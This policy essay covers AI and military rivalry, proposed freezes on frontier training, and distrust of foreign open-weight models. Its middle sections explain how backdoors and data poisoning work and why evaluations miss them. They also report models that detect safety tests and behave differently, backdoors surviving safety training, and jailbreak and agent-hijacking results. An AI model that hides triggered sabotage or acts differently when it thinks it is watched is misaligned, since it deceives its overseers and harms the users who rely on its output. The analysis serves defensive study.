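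Cheating would be tempting too. If both states had stopped at 80, one that secretly trained to 90 would raise its own value from 70 to 75 and lower the other's to 65. In Jervis's view, inspections would help mainly by relieving immediate fears and warning of later dangers.

A state that doesn't yet have enough capability would have a strong reason to reject a freeze if it could improve only by training its own model. At 50 against a rival at 80, it gets a value of only 35, and each additional point of capability below the threshold adds 1.5 points to that value. If it could download a model with a capability of 75, its value would rise to 67.5 without any frontier training. Open-weight models thus remove one reason for weaker states to oppose a freeze, as long as they trust the models enough to use them.

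The result depends heavily on the number 0.5, which sets how much a lead is worth. If it were 0.1, a leader that stopped alone would lose 2 points instead of 10. The formula also assumes that a lead of 20 points is worth twice as much as a lead of 10. Someone who expected a large lead to let one country dominate the other would reject that assumption.

### Which military tasks are contests?

A military task has a threshold if a state can still do it just as well when a rival gets a much better model and the state's own model stays the same. If the state does worse, the task is a contest. The table applies this test to tasks for which armed forces use AI or may soon do so.

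| Task | Kind | Effect of a rival's better model |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, summaries and questions on doctrine | Threshold | Almost none, unless the rival plants false or hidden text |
| Maintenance, supply paperwork and medical records | Threshold | Almost none |
| Planning an operation | Mixed | The rival may plan faster or anticipate the plan |
| Jamming radar and directing drones | Contest | The rival may adapt more quickly |
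| Attacking and defending networks | Contest | The rival may find flaws first |
| Keeping messages secret | Threshold while the encryption is sound | None until the rival finds a way to break it |
| Nuclear retaliation | Threshold while the forces can survive an attack | None unless the rival can find or disable them |

Most of the uses with good public evidence are threshold tasks, such as document work and maintenance. But counting tasks can mislead, because one successful attack on a rival's communications could matter more than a million translated pages, and intelligence services rarely disclose their work on such attacks.

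The level of AI capability that counts as enough can also rise. A network that was safe against last year's attackers may not be safe against this year's, so its defenders may need better tools even if their goals haven't changed. A freeze that bound both sides would limit how quickly a rival could raise that level. If only one side stopped, its defenders would face steadily better attackers.

Open-weight models make contests more even, because both sides can download the same file. The result then depends on things like secret data, the number of chips each side has to run the model, and the skill of its users. A state that is strong in those areas might do quite well under an agreement that stopped frontier training.

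### The case that a lead could be decisive

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang make an influential case that an advantage over rivals in AI could matter enormously. They start from the realist premise that states try to preserve their relative power, and describe two kinds of advantage that AI might provide. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by suddenly disabling their power grids. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could escape nuclear retaliation and do as it liked.

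They see automated AI research as a likely route to a monopoly. A developer might build a system that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed and run 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. A three-month lead would then equal about 30 months of progress at today's pace.

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, told the US Senate that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Mitre's example of such a weapon was a system exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in enemy networks.

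The events of 2026 partly support this case. AI now does part of AI research, and it became much better at finding software flaws, as Mitre had warned it might. But no company kept such abilities to itself for long, and the best open-weight models stayed only months behind. A short lead would be enough for a monopoly if progress became ten times faster, but there is no public evidence of a speed-up that large.

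A strategic monopoly would also require a way around nuclear deterrence. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who develops it. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly told 80,000 Hours that if deterrence fails, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce the others. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might reveal the location of submarines or mobile missile launchers, but nobody has publicly shown that it can. Until someone does, a nuclear-armed state with a near-frontier model keeps its most important protection.

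Hendrycks and colleagues rate a lead highly, but they don't recommend an all-out race. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to a monopoly, first through spying and covert interference with training, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and argue that it already exists. Any attempts at such sabotage haven't stopped American companies from training much stronger models since the paper appeared in March 2025.

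Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development because armed forces want the capabilities that make AI dangerous, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. Yet the standoff would hold back the most dangerous training, and they propose inspections to make that standoff safer. Their objection is mainly to restraint that relies on promises, so it is weaker against an agreement that states could verify and enforce.

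*Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws the link to restraint more directly, arguing that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas racing speeds them up. It also warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if companies made their projects so resistant to hacking and sabotage that only missile strikes could stop them.

### How economic leads might grow

A lead could also become decisive through the economy, without self-improving AI. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better technology encourages wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the technology further. The leader can also invest its profits in more chips and power stations.

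Across a wide range of assumptions, either imitation and the difficulty of investing quickly gradually eliminated the lead in the simulations, or the feedback was strong enough to turn even a modest lead into extreme dominance. The follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to catch up later.

This work describes the possible outcomes but does not establish which one to expect. The rapid spread of near-frontier models in 2026 fits the first outcome in model quality, but a gap in hardware remains. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter account with the same title and author as the report, uses DeepSeek to show that a company can catch up in model quality through greater efficiency while its country remains behind in chips and in everyday use of AI.

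A ban on frontier training would leave other gaps between rivals open, such as the number of chips each has. Suppose the United States and China both stopped with equally good models, but the United States had three times as many chips to run them. It could then run three times as many agents to search for software flaws or work on designs. The freeze would therefore preserve some American advantage, which would make it easier to accept in Washington and harder in Beijing. China might ask for limits on chips as well, or for an end to American export controls.

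### The case that adoption matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he argues that a technology's spread through the economy, which he calls diffusion, matters more in the contest between the United States and China. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, that many industries can use. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in important parts of chemistry, but the United States became the stronger industrial power partly because it trained many engineers and spread machine tools through its factories.

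Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point to a similar case in military history, in which Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany used tanks more systematically in the Second. They also accept that a superintelligent design for a missile defence would be of little use to a country without the factories to build it.

The formula can represent Ding's view if *a* measures how much AI an army uses rather than how good its best model is. If one army uses a model rated 100 in half of the work where it would help, and its rival uses a model rated 90 in 80% of that work, their effective capabilities are 50 and 72. The formula then gives the army with the better model a value of 39 and its rival a value of 81.

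The available evidence on American and Chinese forces supports this argument. The Pentagon had excellent closed models but, according to one official, poor software around them. The PLA has made many requests for DeepSeek, but there is little evidence that it has actually used it. Both militaries are probably getting less than the full benefit of the models they already have.

Writing for RAND, Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that lasting advantage depends more on how a country deploys AI than on how it develops it. The economist Lee Jong-Wha (2026) also sees early signs that AI is following the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, and expects the countries that apply it to determine its economic effects.

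Ding has been sceptical of China on both counts. In a 2024 interview for The New Bazaar, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, he called the country a fast follower in AI. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), he wrote that it had been slow to adopt earlier information technologies and would probably have trouble spreading AI too. Chinese open-weight models may since have narrowed this gap, because factories and government offices can download them for free, though they still need trained staff and usable data to use them productively.

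The speed of adoption is a harder test for the theory. In a South China Morning Post interview reproduced in *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding described a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. GenAI.mil spread through the Pentagon in months, far faster than factories could install electric motors, but reorganising a headquarters around AI agents would take much longer.

A more serious limit is that Ding's evidence concerns whole economies, whereas a code-breaking agency needs only a few specialists. Diffusion probably matters more for threshold tasks, which involve many staff and can use near-frontier models. A frontier lead can still matter in contests where a small team can act quickly. A defence ministry that mostly wants better logistics, planning and analysis is likely to gain more from spending on adoption than on frontier training.

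### How belief in a decisive lead changes behaviour

Leaders have to decide before they know how much a lead is worth, and their beliefs about it can themselves be dangerous. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a decisive advantage wanted more aggressive action, even though this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. These were only exercises, but officials facing a similar report about China might well react the same way.

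In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race driven by this belief would threaten American security. Drawing on Cold War measures that made a surprise attack less rewarding, they recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. They don't propose limits on AI progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war.

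Resilience would make restraint safer. If a country has fixed the flaws in its important networks, replaced vulnerable encryption and protected its nuclear forces, a rival that secretly resumed training would gain less from its lead. In the formula, these measures would lower the value of each point of lead from 0.5 towards 0.1. A state can do much of this work with existing models and ordinary engineers, but would find it harder to test its defences against attacks that only a frontier model could devise.

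## Why do militaries distrust models trained abroad, and can testing settle it?

Defence ministries fear that a foreign developer could have trained a model to fail at a critical moment. Testing can reduce this fear but can't remove it. Testers have found that Chinese models censor political topics and write less secure code for some customers than for others. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer deliberately put one in a model, but backdoors are hard to find, so this is only weak reassurance.

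### Four separate worries

An official who calls a foreign model unsafe may have any of four problems in mind, and running the model on an isolated network solves only the first.

| Worry | Example | Does an isolated network remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to a foreign service | An officer pastes a plan into a chatbot whose servers are in China | Yes |
| Backdoors | The model writes flawed code when the request names a certain customer | No |
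| Slanted or censored answers | A briefing on Taiwan repeats Beijing's position | No |
| Dependence on the supplier | The developer stops publishing new versions | No, but the old version keeps working |

Weights are numbers and can't send data anywhere, but the software that runs them can. Some older file formats for weights can also carry program code that runs when a user opens the file. A ministry therefore has to check the software as well as the model. If the check misses malicious code, a network with no outside connection still prevents that code from sending data out.

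No test can settle the question of dependence, because it concerns what a company or government will do later. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

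The comparison is useful but exaggerates the danger of a cut-off, because a phone network needs spare parts and updates from its manufacturer and a downloaded model doesn't. The committees' stronger argument is that models are harder to trace than hardware, since anyone can adapt and rename a model before putting it into another product.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

A developer can create a backdoor with ordinary training. Most of the training examples show normal behaviour, such as secure code in reply to a request for code. A few contain a trigger, perhaps an unusual phrase, followed by the harmful behaviour the developer wants. Training rewards the model for predicting both kinds of example well, so it learns to behave normally unless the trigger appears. This can work even if the model has no awareness of deceiving anyone.

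An outsider can do something similar, called data poisoning, by publishing documents where a developer's software will collect them for training. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested that assumption by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If each document had 1,000 tokens, they would make up about one millionth of the largest dataset. The paper found the same pattern with poisoned fine-tuning data.

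The main backdoor in these experiments only made models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than making them write subtly flawed code for one customer. The models were also far smaller than those at the frontier, and an attacker would still have to get the poisoned documents past a developer's filters. Even so, the result weakens the case for trusting a model on the basis of its developer's location. An American company that trains on the public web could unknowingly include documents poisoned by a foreign intelligence service. A hostile developer could plant a backdoor much more easily, however, because it chooses the training data itself.

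### Why ordinary evaluation can miss it

An ordinary evaluation measures how a model behaves on typical requests, and a backdoored model is designed to behave well on those. If the backdoor's trigger occurred in one of every 100,000 requests, a test with 6,000 questions, slightly more than EdgeRunner's military comparison used, would have only about a 6% chance of including it. Even if the test did include the trigger and the model answered wrongly, the tester would probably take that one wrong answer for an ordinary mistake.

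Testers can't try every possible trigger either. If the trigger is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities. Checking them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

A useful trigger has to appear when the attacker wants it to, though, which narrows the search. A foreign intelligence service would probably choose something that occurs naturally in its target's work, such as the name of a military unit, a place or a date. It could also plant the trigger in an email or web page that it expects the target to feed to the model. Testers can guess at least some of these triggers, and they can send thousands of requests that differ only in the customer's name and compare the results.

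Such comparisons need large samples to find small effects. If about 60% of a model's programs have flaws anyway, a tester would need roughly 9,400 programs for each customer to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point increase. That is practical for code, because automated attacks can test each program without a person. It is harder for intelligence summaries, where someone has to judge what the model left out.

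Models may also recognise tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

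American models can also distinguish tests from real use, so this ability isn't evidence of a Chinese plot. But it makes a good test result less informative, because a model may behave differently when it identifies a situation as real. A ministry can partly solve this problem by testing the model on real files from its own work, which it can do safely if it holds the weights.

### Can anyone find or remove a backdoor?

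The best-known experiment on removing backdoors is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond to them safely.

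The backdoors could survive all three. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, emphasises that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The bad behaviour disappeared in tests but still occurred when the real trigger appeared, so the training made the models look safer than they were.

Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that any commercial model has one. It is also old by the standards of the field, but its main lesson for a defence ministry is still valid. Fine-tuning a foreign model on military documents does not guarantee that a hidden behaviour is gone.

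Detection has looked more promising in the laboratory. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that a simple statistical classifier could detect almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, using the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They warned that deliberately inserted backdoors might be unusually easy to detect this way, and that naturally arising deception might not be. A skilled attacker could also train a model to hide the signal, so the laboratory result may not hold for a real attack.

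Removal is easier when testers already know what to look for. Hirundo, which sells model-editing tools, reported such a case in October 2026 with Qwen3-Coder, an Alibaba coding model.

### Tests of code for different customers

CrowdStrike, an American security company, published the first well-known result in November 2025. It found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% without such wording (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*). When CrowdStrike asked for a web application for a Uyghur community centre, R1 left out logins.

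CrowdStrike thought the flaw was more plausibly a side effect of training than sabotage by DeepSeek. Training a model to avoid or condemn certain subjects might also make it do worse work when those subjects come up. This explanation is reasonable because a developer who wanted to harm Tibetan organisations would gain little from a flaw that appears so inconsistently. But the result can't rule out sabotage, and a victim would have the same insecure program either way.

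The consulting firm Booz Allen later tested four Chinese coding models. Three of them produced code with more security flaws if the prompt named the US government as the customer, and the increase was largest for Qwen3-Coder, at 130%. This finding is more worrying for a defence ministry than the Tibet result, because the trigger would appear constantly in the ministry's work. The finding still doesn't show whether the cause is sabotage or a side effect.

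Hirundo ran Qwen3-Coder on its own machines and had it build the same small web service repeatedly, changing only the phrase that identified the customer. Each service let users store a secret. Hirundo then attacked the finished services with a public set of exploits, so it counted only flaws that an attacker could use.

Hirundo says the model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable service for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026) gives the rates as 70% and 59%. With 190 services for each customer, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 40 if the customer's name made no difference. This is fair evidence of a real effect, but it is not overwhelming, because Hirundo compared several customers and kinds of flaw.

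For a Hong Kong democracy group, the services were 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. Even when the model was told to follow good security practice, services for the American contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer, although this comparison used only 70 services per prompt.

Hirundo then edited the weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. All three gaps disappeared, and on ten other coding tasks the edited model produced working programs as often as the original. This suggests that the political training and the weaker code are connected, as they would be if the weaker code were a side effect. It doesn't prove the connection, because editing a model can disturb several behaviours at once.

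Hirundo sells this kind of editing, so it stood to gain from finding both a problem and a fix. It also tested no American models. References to a defence contractor might change the code that any model writes, perhaps because the model attempts a more complicated program. Testing American models with the names reversed would be an easy way to find out.

Qwen3-Coder wrote hackable services for the Chinese contractor 59% of the time, so its code needs checking before deployment, whatever the customer's nationality. If a review caught 90% of the hackable services in each group, about 7 in 100 of the American contractor's services would still be hackable, and about 6 in 100 of the Chinese contractor's. Good review would therefore improve security far more than removing the difference between customers, unless a saboteur had designed the flaws to escape it.

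### Tests by governments

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of them, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had inserted into their tasks. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

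The first two results show weak defences, not intent. DeepSeek may have put less effort into training its models to resist manipulation. In CAISI's tests, the later GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hijacking better than other open-weight models, which also suggests that these weaknesses depend more on the developer's priorities than on its nationality.

The political answers are different because developers train for them deliberately, to comply with Chinese rules that require public AI services to follow the state's values. In Hirundo's own test, a Qwen3.6 model censored its answers or followed the Party's position 89.8% of the time on politically sensitive topics, and editing the weights cut this to 2.8%. The censorship is probably aimed at domestic users rather than foreign intelligence analysts, but an analyst who used the unedited model to draft a paper on Taiwan would probably still get censored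 or slanted text.

Government testing has focused more on what Chinese models can do than on hidden behaviors they might have. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark of how well models can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. A high score would matter to anyone defending a network, but it would not show whether Kimi is safe to use on one.

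The conclusion of the House committees' November 2026 report goes further than its public evidence. Its fifth finding is that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The work on triggers and code supports the claim that this is possible. The finding alone doesn't show whether such differences are deliberate or a side effect. The committees also drew on classified briefings that outsiders can't assess.

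### How much does access to the weights help?

Supporters of open-weight models reply that a ministry can inspect the weights, retrain them and run the model offline, none of which a closed service on the developer's servers allows. This answers some of the worries well and others only partly.

Access to a model's weights lets users measure its internal activity and run unlimited tests without the developer's knowledge. Earlier test results still apply because the weights don't change. However, users usually can't predict the model's behaviour by inspecting the weights.

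Retraining works well for behaviour a ministry can see. The House committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A ministry can use the same techniques to reduce censorship, but it can't target behaviour it hasn't found.

Isolation protects data and makes it harder for an attacker to send a trigger. But a trigger can arrive inside an intercepted message or a captured document, or it can be a date, which nobody has to send. The damage can also spread beyond the isolated network, because if the model writes a flawed program, the weakness goes wherever staff install it.

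A ministry's options for reducing the remaining risk depend on the task. For translation, it can compare the output of two models from different developers, which helps guard against both backdoors and ordinary mistakes. For software, it can combine human review with automated tests and keep foreign models away from the most sensitive programs. Letting any model choose targets without review would be unwise, and a foreign model adds the possibility that someone has arranged for it to fail during a war.

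The United States and China can avoid the problem more easily, because each has near-frontier models from its own companies and does not need to run the other's. Countries without such companies have a harder choice, and some evidently accept the risk, as the South Korean team did when it built a defence model on Qwen.

### What governments have banned

The broadest American order covers civilian agencies. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security told them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. The order dates from 24 July 2026, but the government published it only on 20 October. It relies on a 2018 supply chain security law, lets agencies request exceptions, and doesn't apply to their national security systems.

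The annual defence act for 2026 separately directs the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants a wider ban. His No Adversarial AI Act would keep all models from foreign adversaries off federal systems, according to the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), but Congress had not passed it when the committee published that statement in October.

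Many allied restrictions deal mainly with data. In February 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek's products and web services from government devices, and South Korea's defence ministry blocked access to the service on its computers. A government can impose a ban of this kind and still run Chinese weights on a closed network. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that EU agencies are evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure.

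Bans that cover derivatives are harder to enforce. The American order extends to third-party products that use DeepSeek's technology, so agencies have to know what their suppliers' products are built on. *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes research by the network equipment company Cisco, which found that a country-of-origin label can conceal the models behind a product. Luria gives the example of Cursor, an American coding tool whose model started from Kimi.

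American models may also have influenced Chinese ones. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models. If the accusation is right, Kimi and Qwen learned partly from Claude and GPT, and a model's country of origin is an imprecise guide to how it behaves. The advisory alleges copying, which is not evidence of backdoors.

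The House committees want a standard for model provenance, which records who trained a model, on what data, and who has handled it since. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists this among the committees' 12 recommendations, along with an "AI bill of materials" that would name a product's components. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Records would help buyers enforce a ban, but they depend on suppliers telling the truth and can't show what a developer put in the training data.

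Other proposals rely more on information than on bans. A bill that was advancing through Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that it would not serve American interests either to ban advanced Chinese models or to ignore their risks.

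The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of the center's report with a critical introduction, says the assessments would cover ways to bypass a model's safeguards and hijack agents. Three days is probably enough to run standard tests of both, but it is far too short for a serious search for hidden triggers, and a quick favourable assessment could give buyers false confidence.

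### China's distrust of American technology

Chinese officials have similar fears about American products. In mid-2026, China's industry ministry used a vulnerability database it runs to warn of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The ministry said that several versions released between April and June sent sensitive information about users to remote servers without their consent, and it told organisations to remove or upgrade the tool.

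The Global Times editorial *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a state media commentary, cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had quietly deployed the software in March to spy on customers in China. A member of the Claude Code team said it was an experiment to prevent account abuse and detect distillation. The editorial calls this explanation unconvincing and questions why the company hid the function if its purpose was innocent.

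The incident does show intent to collect information, since a program doesn't conceal data about its users' location by accident. But the function was in the software on users' computers, not in the model's weights, so it is a reason to worry about data collection rather than the kind of backdoor that *Sleeper Agents* studied. The incident also shows how each side's precautions can confirm the other's suspicions. Anthropic was looking for the copying that American agencies complain about, and Beijing treated the search as espionage.

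Chips raise the same problem. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A buyer would struggle to verify this, because a modern chip has billions of components and opening one for inspection usually destroys it.

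Chinese suppliers use this distrust to sell domestic hardware. The Jamestown Foundation found that Shanxi 100 Trust, which won large DeepSeek contracts from the PLA, advertised domestic core components and built its systems mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips.

PLA-affiliated researchers who favour DeepSeek also take the risks of open code seriously, even when the code is Chinese. To guard against tampering and leaks, they propose "federated verification", watermarks that would let investigators trace a model, and multifactor authentication for users. These measures could help the PLA notice that someone had stolen or replaced its copy. They would help much less if poisoned documents had entered DeepSeek's training data before the PLA downloaded the model.

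## Will states insist on training their own models, and how good must these be?

Some governments already support models trained in their own countries, and some will probably insist on having one. Most of these models are well below the frontier, but a ministry using one still knows who trained it. An agreement could therefore permit this kind of training and still rule out frontier training. The main risk is that a government that wants a model it controls may soon want one that can compete with the best, as happened in South Korea.

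### From distrust to domestic training

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) argues that a state can fully escape dependence on foreigners only by training a model from scratch and running it on its own chips. Closed American models can become unavailable at short notice, and Washington temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5. Open-weight licences are becoming stricter, and developers may stop publishing weights. Its hypothetical example is a user in 2028 who is stuck with a 2027 model because nobody has released a better one.

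The argument for states training their own models combines a fear about a model's origin with a fear of falling behind. A domestic model of almost any quality reduces the fear about origin but doesn't remove it, because its developer could still collect poisoned documents from the web. Reducing the fear of falling behind takes either a steady supply of better models or a restraint on frontier training, which would leave rivals with older models too.

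### France and Mistral

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives its forces and attached bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, access to Mistral's models and services. Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, reports that Mistral will install the models on French infrastructure and fine-tune them on defence data. The agreement runs for three years, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement and works with Mistral on robotics and embedded systems.

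Private investors pay for most of the training. Mistral had raised about €3.7 billion by July 2026, according to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026), and it sells to companies as well as governments. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. In October 2026 it published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. According to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026), Mistral had said beforehand that Large 4 would be the strongest open-weight model outside China, conceding that Chinese models were better.

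The French armed forces ministry says in its summary, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*, that AMIAD's strategy is to keep deploying the best available solutions while preserving French sovereignty. These aims conflict when the best model is American. Stronger American models were on sale when France signed with Mistral, so the ministry was evidently willing to give up some capability for a supplier it trusted.

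### South Korea's contest

South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national model. The government gives chips, data and money to several teams and eliminates the weakest about every six months. Kan and colleagues put the total budget at about $350 million. In the first round, the government rented the equivalent of 3,000 H100 chips and spent about $45 million on data such as books, news articles and broadcasts.

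The rules allowed teams to copy a foreign design but required them to train every component themselves from scratch. The government disqualified Naver, a large internet company, because its entry used parts of Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound.

In August 2026, Motif 3 had the best score among the remaining teams' models, 47 on Artificial Analysis's index. The leading closed models scored 61 to 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). The government had wanted 95% of the leaders' performance and got about 75%. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so these scores aren't comparable with later ones. Kan and colleagues emphasise that Motif 3 beat the best American open-weight models of the time, but they also say that a ten-point gap almost always means a step change in capability. Motif 3 was at least 14 points behind the leading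 closed models.

Motif was nevertheless eliminated because expert reviewers and test users ranked it last. The teams still competing are LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. SK Telecom has agreed with the defence ministry to compress its 519-billion-parameter model, A.X K1, and train it further on defence data. The stated aim is more efficient administration, for which a model below the frontier should be good enough.

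The government has since decided that the contest isn't ambitious enough. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a separate plan to invest 4.7 trillion won, about ten times the contest's budget, with matching money from companies. Most of it would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. The science ministry cited national security needs, and its vice minister said that Anthropic's Mythos had completely changed the global competition. Parliament is due to vote on the budget in December, and work would start in March 2027.

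Despite its name, the frontier project may aim only at a near-frontier model. Its goal is to surpass the open models from Moonshot and Alibaba, according to *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026).

### India's language models

India's reasons for training its own models have as much to do with language as with security. Its government approved an AI programme worth about $1.25 billion in March 2024. A year later it chose the startup Sarvam AI to build a national model and offered it the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months. In early 2026 Sarvam released two models designed largely for Indian languages, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Such models can be worth having even if foreign models reason better, because foreign developers have less reason to collect good data in Marathi or Odia.

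### The American search for an alternative to Chinese weights

The United States has the best closed models but has struggled to match China's open-weight ones. Companies, not the government, pay for the effort to catch up. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored below Motif 3 in the summer of 2026, even though Motif had fewer than 30 employees. Kan and colleagues' explanation is that open models aren't Nvidia's main business. They think Nvidia supports open models to avoid depending on a few huge customers, most of which are designing their own chips.

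Reflection, the startup that the Pentagon admitted to its classified networks along with Nvidia, raised $2 billion in October 2025. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro.

How good an American alternative has to be depends on who will use it. The Pentagon can order its contractors to avoid Chinese models, so for defence work the replacement only has to be adequate. A private company will switch from Kimi only if the American model is about as good for the price. Competing with Chinese models for customers therefore creates more pressure to train near the frontier than military distrust does.

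### China's "algorithmic sovereignty"

Algorithmic sovereignty is the Chinese idea that China should not depend on foreigners for its AI. The Jamestown Foundation found that Chinese sources present DeepSeek's success as a political achievement for algorithmic sovereignty as well as a technical one. The idea covers the whole system, including the chips that run the model. A Chinese standards association has a programme to replace foreign hardware and software with domestic products.

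The state supports this mainly by helping companies. Luong reports that three provincial-level governments have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. She also describes a policy of innovation within limits set by the Communist Party, so sovereignty includes control over what models may output.

China's independence in AI has been incomplete, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips. It also has not required the world's best model, since PLA units asked for DeepSeek when American closed models were ahead. A restraint on frontier training that let China keep and adapt its own models would probably preserve most of its algorithmic sovereignty. China would find it much harder to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

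### What a national programme needs

A programme needs chips, electricity, data and a few skilled people. The team can be very small, as Motif shows. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million, although this leaves out salaries and data. A state would also have to repeat the work regularly to keep its model up to date.

Chips are the hardest part of a national AI program to source domestically. South Korea can pay for buildings and power stations, but its AI chip companies remain well behind Nvidia. A ministry that trains its own model to avoid foreign influence may therefore still have to trust foreign hardware.

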